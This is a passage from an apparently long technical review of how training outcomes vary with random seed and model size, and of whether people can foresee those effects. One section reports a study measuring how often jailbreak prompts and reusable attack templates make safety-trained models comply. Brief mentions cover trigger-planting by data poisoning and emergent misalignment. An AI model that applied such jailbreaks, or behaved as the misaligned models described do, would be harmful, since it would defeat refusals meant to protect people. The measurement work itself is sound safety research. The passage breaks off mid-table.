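The term $D\Delta$ can magnify differences while units cross regions where the loss is not convex. The term $H\Delta$ damps them through the units' shared errors, and $\varepsilon$ keeps adding new differences of size $1/\sqrt N$. Once the loss is close to zero, $D\Delta$ magnifies differences very little. Glasgow and Bruna prove that in a wide enough network with one hidden layer, the difference stays small for all time if the infinite network's loss falls faster than $1/t^2$ and some regularity conditions hold. *Global Convergence in Deep Networks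 via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026) reports that exponential bounds remain common in other cases, and describes proofs that avoid them by adding random noise to every training step.

*Large datasets.* In a simple model with unstructured data, Bordelon and Pehlevan find that the variance of the training error grows in proportion to the number of examples divided by the width. According to *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks* (2025), the kernel can differ strongly from its infinite-width form when the number of examples is comparable to the width. Vyas and colleagues saw close agreement even though practical datasets contain far more examples than any layer has units, possibly because real examples resemble one another and so contain fewer independent patterns than there are examples.

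High learning rates don't always magnify the differences between training runs. Bordelon and Pehlevan trained two-layer networks with 500 units on one example at the edge of stability, and the variance between seeds shrank even while the kernel oscillated. But if the infinite network trains chaotically, width helps very little. Making the network 100 times as wide shrinks the initial deviation tenfold, which makes training predictable for only three or four more steps if differences double at every step.

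The theorems usually limit the squared error averaged over all inputs, which leaves room for large differences on rare ones. If the limit is 0.0001 and one kind of input makes up 1 in 10,000 cases, two networks could differ by a full point on that kind of input and still be within the limit, provided they agree exactly on everything else. This matters for a medical model because wrong answers may do the most harm in the rarest cases.

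### Scaling laws

The most widely used forecasts for large models come from measurements rather than from these limits. Within one family of networks, the average loss on test data falls along a smooth curve as size, data and computation increase. In its simplest form, this scaling law is

$$\text{loss}\approx a\,C^{-b}$$

where $C$ is the amount of computation and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to small models. With $b = 0.05$, ten times the computation reduces the loss by about 11%. Forecasts also tolerate some error in $b$. For a model with 10,000 times the computation, the formula predicts 63% of the original loss. If the true exponent is 0.045 instead, the result will be 66%.

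OpenAI made the best-known forecast of this kind for its language model GPT-4. According to its 2023 technical report, the company predicted GPT-4's final loss on a body of OpenAI's own code, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth as much computation as GPT-4. The forecast nearly matches the result on the published chart, though the report gives no numerical error. OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's success on groups of programming problems, but the model did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

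Nobody can yet reliably calculate the exponent for a realistic model before training any models, as Simon and colleagues acknowledge. Researchers have proposed explanations based on the structure of the data, the network and the training method, but forecasts still depend on a measured trend continuing. An infinite-width limit with a fixed dataset can't explain the trend by itself, because an infinitely wide network can fit all its training data perfectly.

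### Carrying settings from small models to large ones

The theory of wide networks has been more directly useful for choosing settings. Under the usual way of scaling a network, the best learning rate falls as width increases, so a value tuned on a small model is too high for a large one. A scheme called maximal update parameterization, or μP, extends the feature-learning limit to networks of any depth. It writes settings such as the learning rate in the form

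$$\eta=\eta_0\,N^{c}$$

and chooses the exponent $c$ for each kind of weight so that a training step changes the network's internal signals by a similar amount at every width. The remaining constant $\eta_0$ then has nearly the same best value in small and large models, which experiments with language models of different widths confirm.

Testing settings on a small model can save a lot of computation. If a small model takes 1% of the computation of a large one, testing 20 learning rates on it takes a fifth of the computation of one large run, instead of 20 large runs. The setting that gives the lowest loss carries over to the large model, but the small model's answers do not.

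Simon and colleagues note that the proof applies to infinitely wide networks and doesn't fully explain why the method works so well at ordinary widths. There is some evidence that, as width increases, the few quantities that determine the best settings stabilize long before the networks become alike in every respect.

### Abilities that appear in some runs and not in others

A smooth fall in loss can hide abrupt changes in what a model can do. Part of the abruptness comes from how answers are scored. If a model gets each digit of a 40-digit sum right 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole sum right 13% of the time. At 99% per digit, this rises to 67%. A forecaster can account for this by first predicting the accuracy per digit.

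Differences between seeds are harder to deal with. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small transformers of different sizes to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs split into those that had learned a method that worked on longer numbers and those that had not. In most cases, the share of successful runs rose gradually with model size. Someone who trained only one model per size could see either a sudden jump or a steady improvement, depending on the seed.

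Suppose successful runs score 90% and failed ones 10%. If the chance of success rises from 20% to 80%, the average score rises smoothly from 26% to 74%, although no run scores near the average. Zhao and colleagues still found two groups of runs when they replaced accuracy with a continuous measure based on the loss, so the division isn't just an effect of how runs are scored.

They found the same pattern in language models from the Qwen2.5 family. To imitate separate training runs, they gave each copy new random weights in its last attention layer and output layer, then trained all its weights on a mixture of news text and multiple-choice questions. There were 80 copies for each mixture. In the model with 0.5 billion weights, the results depended on the share of questions in the mixture:

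| Share of questions | Results of the 80 copies |
|---|---|
| 5% | most score near 0% |
| 10% | one group near 0%, another at 25% or above |
| more than 20% | all score around or above 25% |

Guessing gives 25%, so much of the difference between the two groups was whether they had learned to answer in the required format. With the 10% mixture, a model with 1.5 billion weights consistently scored around or above 25%. These copies shared nearly all their starting weights, so fully separate training runs could vary more.

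Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied Pythia language models that had trained separately from the beginning, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. In one task, the model had to continue a sequence of numbers that had started to repeat. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this, and those that did learned it at very different times. Larger models learned it earlier on average. All ten seeds succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million weights, though ten successes out of ten are still compatible with a true success rate of about 75%.

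The ability appeared when a model learned which earlier tokens to attend to. Baherwani and colleagues took a copy of a model saved just before it acquired an ability, and replaced its attention patterns in up to 16 places with those from the next saved copy. This recovered most of the improvement. In a separate artificial task, nudging the model towards the correct attention pattern made it learn smoothly and almost immediately. The random part therefore seems to be how long the model takes to find the pattern, and a run with a fixed number of steps may end before it does.

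These results suggest that, for any one ability, outcomes vary most between seeds at intermediate model sizes, where some runs learn the ability and others don't. Larger models learn it more reliably. But they may also be close to the threshold for harder abilities that small models never learn, so increasing model size can shift the unpredictability to new tasks rather than eliminating it.

### Learning mechanics and its critics

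Simon and colleagues argue that the regularities in this section belong to an emerging theory, which they call learning mechanics and compare to physics. They think the obstacle is complexity rather than missing information, since researchers can observe every step of training. Physicists faced a similar obstacle with gases and overcame it by predicting a few large-scale quantities. For neural networks, such quantities include the loss, the largest curvature and the average path of the weights, which central flows describe.

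Their case also rests on similarities between quite different networks. For example, image generators with different designs can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random input. The internal signals of different models also seem to become more alike as the models grow, though how alike they look depends on how researchers measure similarity.

Much of this work builds on what Simon and colleagues call the Discretization Hypothesis, the idea that a finite network roughly approximates an infinite one, as a grid of weather measurements approximates a continuous atmosphere. If this is right, larger models should usually come closer to a common limit. The hypothesis is not yet precise or proven. Evidence that finite size gives networks some general benefit they couldn't get any other way would count against it.

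Critics reply that the theory has mostly explained what experiments had already shown. Its clearest practical success is the transfer of settings, which they think engineers could also have worked out from toy models or by trial and error. Others suspect that the important regularities lie in the data, so a theory of training alone will miss them. Simon and colleagues agree that a theory of data is necessary but see it as part of the same programme. They also argue that partial theories can help with large models long before a complete one exists.

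Critics also object that learning mechanics isn't meant to identify which method a particular network has learned, and so can't be used to check that network for dangerous behaviour. This disagreement is less about the facts than about what should count as a theory of deep learning. Simon and colleagues explicitly aim to describe averages and coarse statistics, and leave the mechanisms inside individual models to interpretability research, which they compare to biology. A mature version of their theory might give the probability that a model of a certain size learns to continue a repeated sequence. A developer would probably still have to train and test the model to find out whether it learns to do so from a particular seed.

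## Repeated training runs of language models of different sizes

The most direct way to test whether variation between runs grows with model size is to train language models of several sizes, repeating the training several times at each size. Few groups can afford this for large models, so the most detailed evidence comes from models with well under a billion weights.

### Ten runs at each of five sizes

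The broadest set of repeated runs comes from *PolyPythias* (2025), by van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues. They extended Pythia, a family of language models with public training data and checkpoints. At each of five sizes (14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million weights), they added nine runs to the existing one. Every run trained for 143,000 steps on about 300 billion tokens of English text. Runs of the same size differed only in their starting weights and the composition of their batches.

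The researchers measured stability by the standard deviation of a result between seeds. With two exceptions, accuracy was similar across the ten runs of each size. To compare single answers, they used Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of questions on which two models agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. On multiple-choice science questions, kappa between finished runs was about 0.5. If two models would agree on 25% of four-choice questions by chance, the runs agreed on about 62.5% of the questions and gave different answers to the rest, despite similar accuracy.

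A model at step 10,000 also had a kappa of about 0.5 with its own final version. By this measure, changing the seed changed about as many answers as the last nine tenths of training did. Agreement between seeds was highest, at about 0.7, around step 1,000, when the models had learned very little. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the models were all choosing the same wrong answers at that point.

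Both exceptions were models with 410 million weights. Their accuracy on some tasks was more than two standard deviations from the average for their size, and their loss had jumped suddenly during training. If outliers were equally likely at every size, there would be about a 4% chance that both were among the largest models. This is very weak evidence that larger models fail more often, because it comes from only two runs.

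The learning rate may matter more than size. In *Straight to Zero* (2025), Bergsma, Dey and colleagues trained a model with 111 million weights five times at each of many learning rates. The final loss was almost identical across seeds, except when the learning rate was very high and stayed constant. In those runs, the loss sometimes jumped and did not fully recover.

Statistics of the weights revealed the two outliers long before their accuracy dropped. Van der Wal and colleagues sorted each checkpoint into one of five states based on these statistics. The eight normal runs passed through the states in order, while the outliers fell back into earlier ones. States defined on most of the smaller models also separated the outliers from the normal runs. But forecasting a run's final accuracy this way required at least 120,000 of its 143,000 steps, which is too late to save much computation.

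### How far apart the runs' predictions are

Accuracy and agreement on multiple-choice questions miss many differences between language models, which assign a probability to every possible next token. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared these probabilities directly. Their measure is the expected Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two runs:

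$$D=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_s p_A(s)\ln\frac{p_A(s)}{p_B(s)}\right]$$

The sum is over every possible next token $s$, and $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the probabilities that runs A and B give it. The average is over many pairs of runs and many contexts (pieces of preceding text). $D$ is zero if the runs always give the same probabilities.

Suppose that a sentence can continue with only "mat" or "floor", and that run A gives "mat" a probability of 80%:

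| Probability of "mat" in run B | KL divergence from A to B |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.09 |
| 20% | 0.83 |

In the 60% case, both runs assign "mat" the higher probability, so their disagreement rate on this word would be zero. The KL divergence would still be greater than zero because the runs differ in how confident they are.

Fehlauer and colleagues applied the measure to five of the ten PolyPythias runs at each size, using 4,662 tokens of text. They found four phases:

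| Training steps | What the models were learning | Difference between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | almost nothing; every token is about equally likely | small and steady |
| 16 to 256 | how common each token is, regardless of context | falls sharply |
| 256 to 2,000 | how to use the context | rises sharply |
| from 2,000 | how to use the context better, including by continuing repeated patterns | falls slowly in larger models |

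The loss fell throughout, even while the seeds were moving apart. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose that "X" always follows one context and "Y" always follows another. Both runs begin by giving each word a probability of 50% in both contexts. Run A then learns to give the correct word 90% in the first context, and run B does the same in the second. Later, each run learns the context it had missed:

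| Stage | Loss of each run | KL divergence between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Neither run uses context | 0.69 | 0 |
| Each run has learned a different context | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Both runs have learned both contexts | 0.11 | 0 |

In the last phase, runs of larger models became more alike faster than runs of smaller ones. Runs of the smallest models barely did, and they ended training about as different as they started. One of the five runs with 410 million weights was an outlier, but that should have made the largest models look less alike, so it cannot explain the trend.

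The trend could still weaken at larger sizes. Every model was trained on the same amount of text, or about 21,000 tokens per weight for the smallest model and 730 for the largest. Van der Wal and colleagues found that accuracy fell during part of training at every size except the largest, and fell most in the smallest models. Such small models may lack the capacity to make stable predictions. If so, making a model larger would help only until it had enough capacity.

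Learning rates also differed between sizes, but this can't explain the whole trend, because the three smallest models shared a learning rate and still differed in how far their runs with different seeds converged.

The average also hides large differences between words. Predictions were fairly stable for frequent words and function words, such as "the" and "of", but unstable for nouns and rare tokens. For rare tokens, the seeds ended further apart than before training. The KL divergence ranges from 0.013 to 2.87 among the example tokens that Fehlauer and colleagues list. Two models with nearly the same average loss can therefore make quite different predictions about an uncommon name or technical term.

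The overall pattern was similar when the models had to choose the grammatical sentence from a pair. The later phases also appeared in MultiBERT models, which predict missing words rather than the next one. But all the text was English, and some of the early changes happened while the learning rate was rising during warm-up.

### Benchmark scores above a billion weights

For models with more than a billion weights, researchers have mostly measured test scores. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models with 1.3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens. Changing the seed moved scores by up to 4 points on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, and by 1 to 3 points on most multiple-choice tests. Scores on some tests that required a written answer varied by 8 or 9 points. The variation was similar when only the starting weights changed, not the data order.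 A two-point advantage for a new design at this scale may be due to chance.

Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten models with seven billion weights on 210 billion tokens. The runs differed only in their starting weights:

| Test | Questions | Average score | Standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 10,042 | 70.1 | 0.12 |
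| PIQA (everyday physics) | 1,838 | 76.9 | 0.39 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 1,165 | 39.7 | 0.87 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | 11.9 | 1.75 |
| COPA (cause and effect) | 100 | 78.8 | 2.04 |

Scores varied most on the tests with the fewest questions. One answer changes the score by a full point on COPA but by only a hundredth of a point on HellaSwag, so chance on the particular test questions probably explains much of the variation.

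These figures are standard deviations, so they look smaller than the swings between runs that Allen-Zhu reports. The best and worst of ten runs typically score about three standard deviations apart. For ARC-Challenge that would be 2.7 points, which is within the range Allen-Zhu reports for most tests. The two studies therefore don't show that scores vary less at seven billion weights than at 1.3 billion.

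*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), by Gao, Wettig and colleagues, reports a much smaller figure. They took a model with 1.6 billion weights that was 90% of the way through its training and finished the run three times, each time on different text. The average score on ten tests had a standard deviation of 0.1 points, although single tests varied by up to 0.9.

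The three runs shared the early stage of training, when networks are most sensitive to perturbations. Averaging also hides much of the variation, because gains on some tests offset losses on others. If the variations on the ten tests were independent, their average would have a standard deviation of about 0.16 points. The result is a useful estimate of the noise from the last stage, but it doesn't show that complete runs would be as similar.

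### A gain that became a loss

Variation between seeds can also change how effective a training method appears. In pre-pretraining, a model trains briefly on artificial sequences, such as nested brackets, before training on human language. One study reported that this let a model with a billion weights reach the same loss with 33% less text, but that figure came from a single run.

Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026), in *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, tested the method with three seeds per setup in models with 253 to 884 million weights. For the smallest models, they tried 48 combinations of human language, artificial language and tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens):

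| Result across the three seeds | Number of setups |
|---|---|
| A gain every time | 20 |
| Gains with some seeds and losses with others | 22 |
| A loss every time | 6 |

If the method had no effect and each result were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, about six of the 48 setups would show three gains. Instead, 20 did, which suggests a real benefit on average, though the setups are not fully independent because they share comparison runs. But in 22 of the setups, a researcher who trained with only one seed could have reported either a gain or a loss, depending on the seed.

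The results varied less in larger models. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) repeated one comparison with three seeds, using models with three billion weights. Average scores rose by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points, but the effect on a grammar test was positive for some seeds and negative for others.

Size is only one possible reason for the steadier gains. The three-billion-weight models were also trained on 32 times as much text, in much larger batches. Yamaguchi and colleagues also averaged scores over ten tests, while Riazhskykh and colleagues measured how much text the method saved.

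### Which jailbreaks work

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a harmful request it should refuse. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, tested whether repeated training runs produce models vulnerable to the same jailbreaks. They started from 75 public models with a billion weights each, one for each combination of 25 pre-training datasets and three seeds. They put each model through the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order each time, which gave 150 models.

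For each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts, they sampled 20 responses from every model and measured how often it failed to refuse. They then calculated how closely these rates matched between models, correcting for sampling noise:

| How the two models are related | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Same pre-training run, different order of safety training | 0.984 |
| Separate pre-training runs with the same seed (one dataset only) | 0.844 |
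| Same data, different pre-training seed | 0.811 |
| Different data and different pre-training seed | 0.779 |

Models pre-trained with the same seed were only slightly more alike than models pre-trained with different seeds. Two of the same-seed runs used the same type of hardware and software, so only uncontrolled differences in the chips' calculations could make their models differ. Those models correlated at only 0.851. As in Summers and Dinneen's image classifiers, rounding had almost as much effect as a new seed.

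Chang and colleagues also compared 91 attack templates, which are reusable texts that an attacker wraps around a harmful request. In 67% of model pairs that shared a pre-training run, the same template worked best on both models. This fell to 27% for pairs pre-trained on the same data with different seeds.

The choice of dataset explained 49% of the variation between models in how often jailbreaks succeeded overall, the pre-training run 32%, and the order of safety training 19%. The automatic judge missed many refusals, but when two of the researchers labeled a sample of responses, models from the same pre-training run were still more alike than models from different runs.

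The study also compares model sizes, but with only three pre-training runs per size. With the same data and different seeds, the correlation was 0.784 at 150 million weights, 0.770 at 300 million and 0.814 at one billion, which is not a steady trend.

*DACE* (2026) compares two safety-training methods with three seeds each, always starting from the same seven-billion-weight model. On one set of jailbreaks, the success rates under the two methods differed by 12.8 points, while the standard deviations between seeds were 0.7 and 1.6 points. This small spread is consistent with the similarity that Chang and colleagues found between models that shared a pre-training run. The comparison does not measure how much a new pre-training run would change the results.

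### Reinforcement learning

Test scores have been fairly stable in some recent reinforcement learning experiments, although this kind of training could let small early differences grow. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) describes models trained to write programs, with three seeds per setup. The standard deviation of the share of problems solved was about 0.7 to 1.0 percentage points for models with seven billion weights and at most about 0.5 for those with 32 billion.

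This is some of the best evidence that larger models vary less in reinforcement learning, but each standard deviation comes from only three runs. With so few runs, one standard deviation must be about six times the other for a standard statistical test to show a difference. The runs at each size also started from the same pre-trained model, so the standard deviations don't include variation from pre-training.

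Other aspects of behaviour have varied more. *Why2Speak* (2026) measures how much a model's behaviour depends on its stated reasoning. When training rewarded only accuracy, the effect was +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 for three seeds, so two researchers with one run each could have drawn opposite conclusions.

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) covers methods meant to stop misbehaviour learned on one task from spreading to others. Inoculation midtraining worked for every seed with one set of training documents, but every other set failed with at least one seed, as did inoculation prompting. The point in training when misbehaviour began also varied widely between seeds, which was not visible in the average curve. A developer who tried an unreliable method once could easily have concluded that it worked.

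The size of the variation also depends on which behaviour researchers measure. In the experiment in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* that fine-tuned a model with 35 billion weights, the models from all three runs reasoned entirely in Greek, as intended, and at a similar length. But the share of questions on which a model never gave its answer in the requested form ranged from 3% to 41%.

### From these models to frontier models

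The largest language models with several complete, public pre-training runs appear to be the three-billion-weight models of Yamaguchi and colleagues. These runs were short, at 21 billion tokens each, or about seven per weight. The billion-weight models that Chang and colleagues used were trained on 100 billion tokens. Madaan and colleagues trained larger models, but the checkpoints are not public, according to van der Wal and colleagues. Chang and colleagues state that each of the Madaan runs took about 15,000 hours of computation on A100 graphics chips.

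Current models are often trained on tens of trillions of tokens, roughly a hundred times as many as the models of Madaan and colleagues. The most advanced are also much larger and go through long reinforcement learning. Extending a trend from models with 410 million weights, or even seven billion, to such models means assuming that none of these differences affects the trend.

Other findings cast doubt on that assumption. Longer pre-training sometimes made fine-tuning less stable, and larger models may be near the threshold for harder abilities that only some runs learn. The number of corrupted documents needed to plant a hidden trigger did not grow with model size. Average loss can follow a smooth scaling law even if all these problems persist.

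The number of runs also limits what these experiments can show. Even with ten runs at each of two sizes, the standard deviation at one size has to be about twice that at the other before a standard test can tell them apart. Rare failures are even harder to measure. If 5% of runs go badly wrong, a set of ten runs has about a 60% chance of containing no failures, and a set of three has about an 86% chance.

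Frontier developers could measure part of the variation more cheaply by repeating only fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The jailbreak results suggest that this would underestimate how much a model trained from scratch could differ, because most of the differences in which attacks worked came from pre-training.

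## Whether people can foresee the effects of a change

Repeated training runs show how much models vary, but not whether anyone could have predicted the differences. A run can produce exactly the same model each time and still surprise the people who designed it. Philosophers have tried to explain why, and researchers have recently tested how well people and language models predict the results of training.

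### Training-opacity

Anders Søgaard calls a neural network inference-opaque if experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it gives a certain output for a certain input. He calls it training-opaque if they cannot say how, in general, its weights resulted from its training data.

People have blamed both kinds of opacity on five properties of neural networks:

- Size: they have a very large number of weights.
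- Continuity: their signals can take any value, not just "yes" or "no".
- Nonlinearity: their outputs are not simple weighted sums of their inputs.
- Instrumentality: their hidden units do not stand for anything that people defined in advance.
- Incrementality: training changes the weights a little at a time, one batch after another.

Søgaard proposes a test to find which of these properties make a model opaque. The test adds one property to a model that people find easy to understand, such as a small decision tree (a series of if-then questions) or a small naive Bayes classifier. If the model becomes opaque, that property is sufficient for opacity.

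A naive Bayes spam filter with a million word frequencies is inference-opaque, because nobody can keep track of all the frequencies that affect how it classifies a long message. But each frequency comes from a simple count that anyone can check, so size alone is enough to make a model inference-opaque but not training-opaque.

Even a linear perceptron with only two weights answered a new input differently depending on which training example came first. Søgaard concludes that incremental training is sufficient for training-opacity unless the method always reaches the same model whatever the order of the examples. ID5R, which builds a decision tree one example at a time, is guaranteed to do so. Søgaard does not consider continuity, nonlinearity or instrumentality sufficient for either kind of opacity.

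Removing the effect of data order would not be enough to make the training of neural networks transparent. Danovski and colleagues found that tiny differences in starting weights could grow exponentially even in full-batch gradient descent, which has no data order.

### What a record of the data order explains

Søgaard calls even a perceptron with two weights training-opaque, partly because nobody normally records the order of its training examples. But engineers can easily do so by saving the random seed, which reproduces every shuffle. Anyone who knows which example came first can work out the perceptron's weights by hand. Søgaard accepts that a network's training is accessible to someone who has its full history, and he counts this as an advantage over human doctors, whose formative experiences nobody has recorded.

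Once the order is known, order dependence alone no longer makes a model opaque. Consider a model with one weight that learns from a series of numbers $x$ by the rule

$$w \leftarrow 0.9\,w + 0.1\,x$$

Gradient descent on the loss $\tfrac12(w-x)^2$ with a learning rate of 0.1 moves the weight $w$ a tenth of the way toward each number $x$. If the weight starts at zero, the numbers 10, 0, 0 give a final weight of 0.81, while 0, 0, 10 give 1. The order matters however long training lasts, but anyone with a record of it can calculate what each number contributed to the final weight. A number that arrived $k$ steps before the last one contributes exactly $0.1 \times 0.9^k$ times its value.

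A deep network is harder to explain from its training record. Engineers can use the record to repeat the run, and methods such as MAGIC can then calculate how one example affected one answer. But the effect of each example depends on the weights when the network trains on it, and those weights depend on all the earlier examples. The remaining difficulty seems to come from the combination of incremental training, nonlinearity and a long training history.

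Søgaard considers the objection that the five properties matter in combination. He replies that many deep networks lack some of them, and that other algorithms share several of them without being inference-opaque. This reply does little to settle what causes training-opacity, because a finished model can be easy to understand even if nobody can explain how training produced it.

His estimate of how much there is to explain also needs correcting. For a network with $n$ weights that has seen $m$ batches, he says that a summary of the training history must cover at least $m \times n^2$ interactions, and he describes this figure as the number of weight updates. But each batch updates each weight once, so there are only $m \times n$ updates. His figure is right only if it counts how every weight influences the update of every other weight. With a million weights and a million batches, there are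 $10^{12}$ updates and $10^{18}$ such influences.

Neither figure is a minimum. The data, code, seed and details of the arithmetic determine every update, so a complete record can be much shorter than a list of updates. A useful summary can also leave a lot out. In the digit classifier that Belrose and Scherlis studied, training left perturbations almost unchanged in most directions, and one sentence can describe all of those directions. Søgaard's broader point still holds, because nobody could read through a large network's training history.

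As a remedy, Søgaard suggests learning to predict the finished model from a few dozen characteristics of its dataset. This method cannot predict the exact weights of a network that starts from random weights, because the same dataset produces different weights with each seed. He also suggests predicting only a property of the model, such as its accuracy. This leaves out much more information about the model, but accuracy usually varies far less between runs than the weights do.

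### Learning opacity

Stein and Raidl study a broader problem. They use "learning opacity" for any lack of understanding of how the weights develop during training, or of related phenomena such as how fast training converges or what kind of minimum it reaches. The philosopher Florian Boge's similar concept of "how-opacity" concerns how a network changes its function in response to data, as opposed to what it has learned.

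Stein and Raidl trace learning opacity to feedback during training and to sensitivity to both the initialization and the training data. They compare the feedback to the relationship between predators and prey. The number of prey limits how often predators hunt successfully, and successful hunts reduce the number of prey. The gradient and the weights affect each other in a similar way.

They argue that this feedback makes it hard to derive a useful formula for the course of training. Researchers have to run experiments and generalize from the results, so they risk the usual statistical mistakes, such as designing experiments that favour the result they hope for, defining their concepts vaguely, or relying on statistical tests whose assumptions don't hold.

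Training with feedback can still be predictable. Linear regression has the same feedback loop, because the slope for one weight usually depends on the values of the others, yet the formula $(I-\eta H)^t$ describes the entire course of training. Feedback becomes much harder to analyse when the curvature also changes as the weights move.

Sensitivity to initialization and to the data limits what Stein and Raidl call pragmatic understanding. People have pragmatic understanding of a system if they can anticipate its characteristic behaviour without exact calculation and intervene in it successfully. An experienced sailor understands a boat this way without solving equations about wind and water. Stein and Raidl argue that machine learning experts often lack this understanding, since they can't tell what a new way of choosing the starting weights or ordering the data will do until they try it.

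Their evidence on data order comes from curriculum learning, in which a network trains on easy examples before hard ones. In a 2009 experiment, Bengio and colleagues first trained a network to recognize squares, circles and equilateral triangles, then switched to more varied rectangles, ellipses and triangles. The network's performance on new images depended on when they switched and on whether they used the easy shapes at all.

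### Initialization strategies and exact starting weights

Stein and Raidl's evidence on starting weights mostly concerns the initialization strategy, which is the probability distribution the computer draws the weights from. They think the strategy matters more than the exact values drawn. They cite work by Glorot and Bengio in which changing the strategy changed the test error by up to 12%, and an experiment by He and colleagues in which a network converged with one strategy but not with another.

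That failure to converge is weaker evidence of opacity than it seems, because a short calculation can predict this kind of failure. Suppose every unit receives $n$ inputs through weights with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$, and outputs zero whenever its weighted sum is negative. Before training, each layer then multiplies the average squared signal by about

$$\frac{n\sigma^2}{2}$$

If $\sigma^2 = 1/n$, each layer halves this quantity, and after 30 layers about a billionth remains. If $\sigma^2 = 2/n$, it stays the same. He and colleagues used this kind of reasoning to derive their strategy. An engineer can therefore foresee that a very deep network may fail with the smaller variance, but the effect of a strategy on final accuracy is much harder to predict.

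Doubling the variance is also a large change compared with those in most of the experiments above. Summers and Dinneen's experiment with a tiny change to one starting weight is stronger evidence that single answers are sensitive than anything Stein and Raidl cite about initialization.

However, accuracy hardly changed in the same experiment, which supports their view that exact starting weights matter less for overall behaviour. Pragmatic understanding is about overall behaviour, so this experiment adds little to their case that experts lack it. Abilities that appear only with some seeds are better evidence. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, the seed could determine whether a small transformer learned to add long numbers, a qualitative difference that nobody could predict from the starting weights.

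Stein and Raidl use Koh and Liang's altered training image as an example of sensitivity to data. The example shows that looking at the data may not be enough to foresee an effect. However, Koh and Liang had calculated the direction of the effect in advance, so the example doesn't show that the effect was impossible to foresee.

### Whether the opacity is irreducible

Stein and Raidl argue that removing or damping sensitivity and feedback would fundamentally change how neural networks learn, so some sources of opacity may be irreducible.

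This argument is convincing when applied to eliminating sensitivity completely, because a model that did not respond to its training data could not learn anything. But developers can reduce sensitivity without eliminating it, for example with wider layers, and the smoothest image classifiers of Engstrom and colleagues lost little accuracy.

Even a chaotic training process can sometimes be predicted without running every step. The chaotic one-weight model has a formula that gives the weight at step 1,000 directly from the starting weight, as long as the calculation keeps enough digits. No such formula is known for practical networks, but nobody has proved that every forecast of their behaviour must take as much work as training them.

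Stein and Raidl themselves see promise in looking for the right level of coarse-graining, which means describing a system by a few summary quantities instead of all its parts. For example, biologists can write equations for the sizes of predator and prey populations without following each animal. Scaling laws and central flows describe training in a similar way, and learning mechanics is an attempt to extend this approach.

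How well people can foresee the effects of a change depends on what they want to predict. If a model's answer changes with the last digit of one starting weight, people can't reliably predict that answer without knowing the digit. At best, they can predict the share of seeds that lead to each answer. They can still predict average loss very well from a coarse description, because the effects of the details that decide single answers largely cancel out.

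A forecast can also be good without explaining anything. Engineers can extend a scaling law to a larger model without knowing why the law holds. They have some pragmatic understanding, because they can anticipate the effect of more computation, but much of the learning process remains opaque to them.

People can also keep some control over a process they can't follow in detail. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (Ratti, 2026) describes scientists' control over machine learning as a matter of degree. This control depends partly on whether they can trace how a result came about and partly on whether the system meets the standards of their field. A laboratory that can't explain how training produced a model can still test the model and refuse to use it.

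### When an update changes an answer

Coarse forecasts do little to help a doctor who enters the same symptoms before and after an update and gets two different diagnoses. In *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, Hatherley (2025) calls it "update opacity" when experts cannot explain why the new version of a model gives a different output from the old one for the same input. He classes it as a kind of inference-opacity because it concerns the reasons for outputs, not how the data produced the weights.

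An update can make a model more accurate overall and still make a doctor's decisions worse for a while, because people who work with a model learn when to trust it, and the update can make that experience misleading. Hatherley discusses one remedy, a compatibility score, which is the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right. If run B's spam filter from the first section replaced run A's, accuracy would stay at 80%, but the compatibility score would be 75%, because the new filter would get only six of the old one's eight correct answers right.

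If the two versions differ only in their seed, there may be no medical reason for the new diagnosis. A developer could explain how each model reached its answer without giving the doctor any reason to prefer one over the other.

### Predictions made before the result was known

People can easily think, after seeing a result, that they would have predicted it, so the researchers who discovered emergent misalignment asked people for predictions before publishing, without revealing that they already had a surprising result. Owain Evans, one of the researchers, told 80,000 Hours that this was "a little survey" and that people did not expect the result. He also knew of no earlier theory that had predicted it. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports that the experts surveyed found the result highly unexpected.

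Both accounts describe the same small survey, so they are not independent evidence. But the survey asked people beforehand, which is better evidence than asking them afterwards. The effect recurred across seeds and many models, so it is a good example of a regular effect that people failed to foresee.

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested foresight on a larger scale. They took pairs of methods from conference papers and asked which one had won on more of the benchmarks in the paper. One pair, for example, consisted of two ways of jailbreaking a model. For 45 pairs about language models, they asked five experts each. They also built a forecasting system by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and giving it a tool for searching earlier papers:

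| Forecaster | Number of pairs | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of five experts | 45 | 48.9% |
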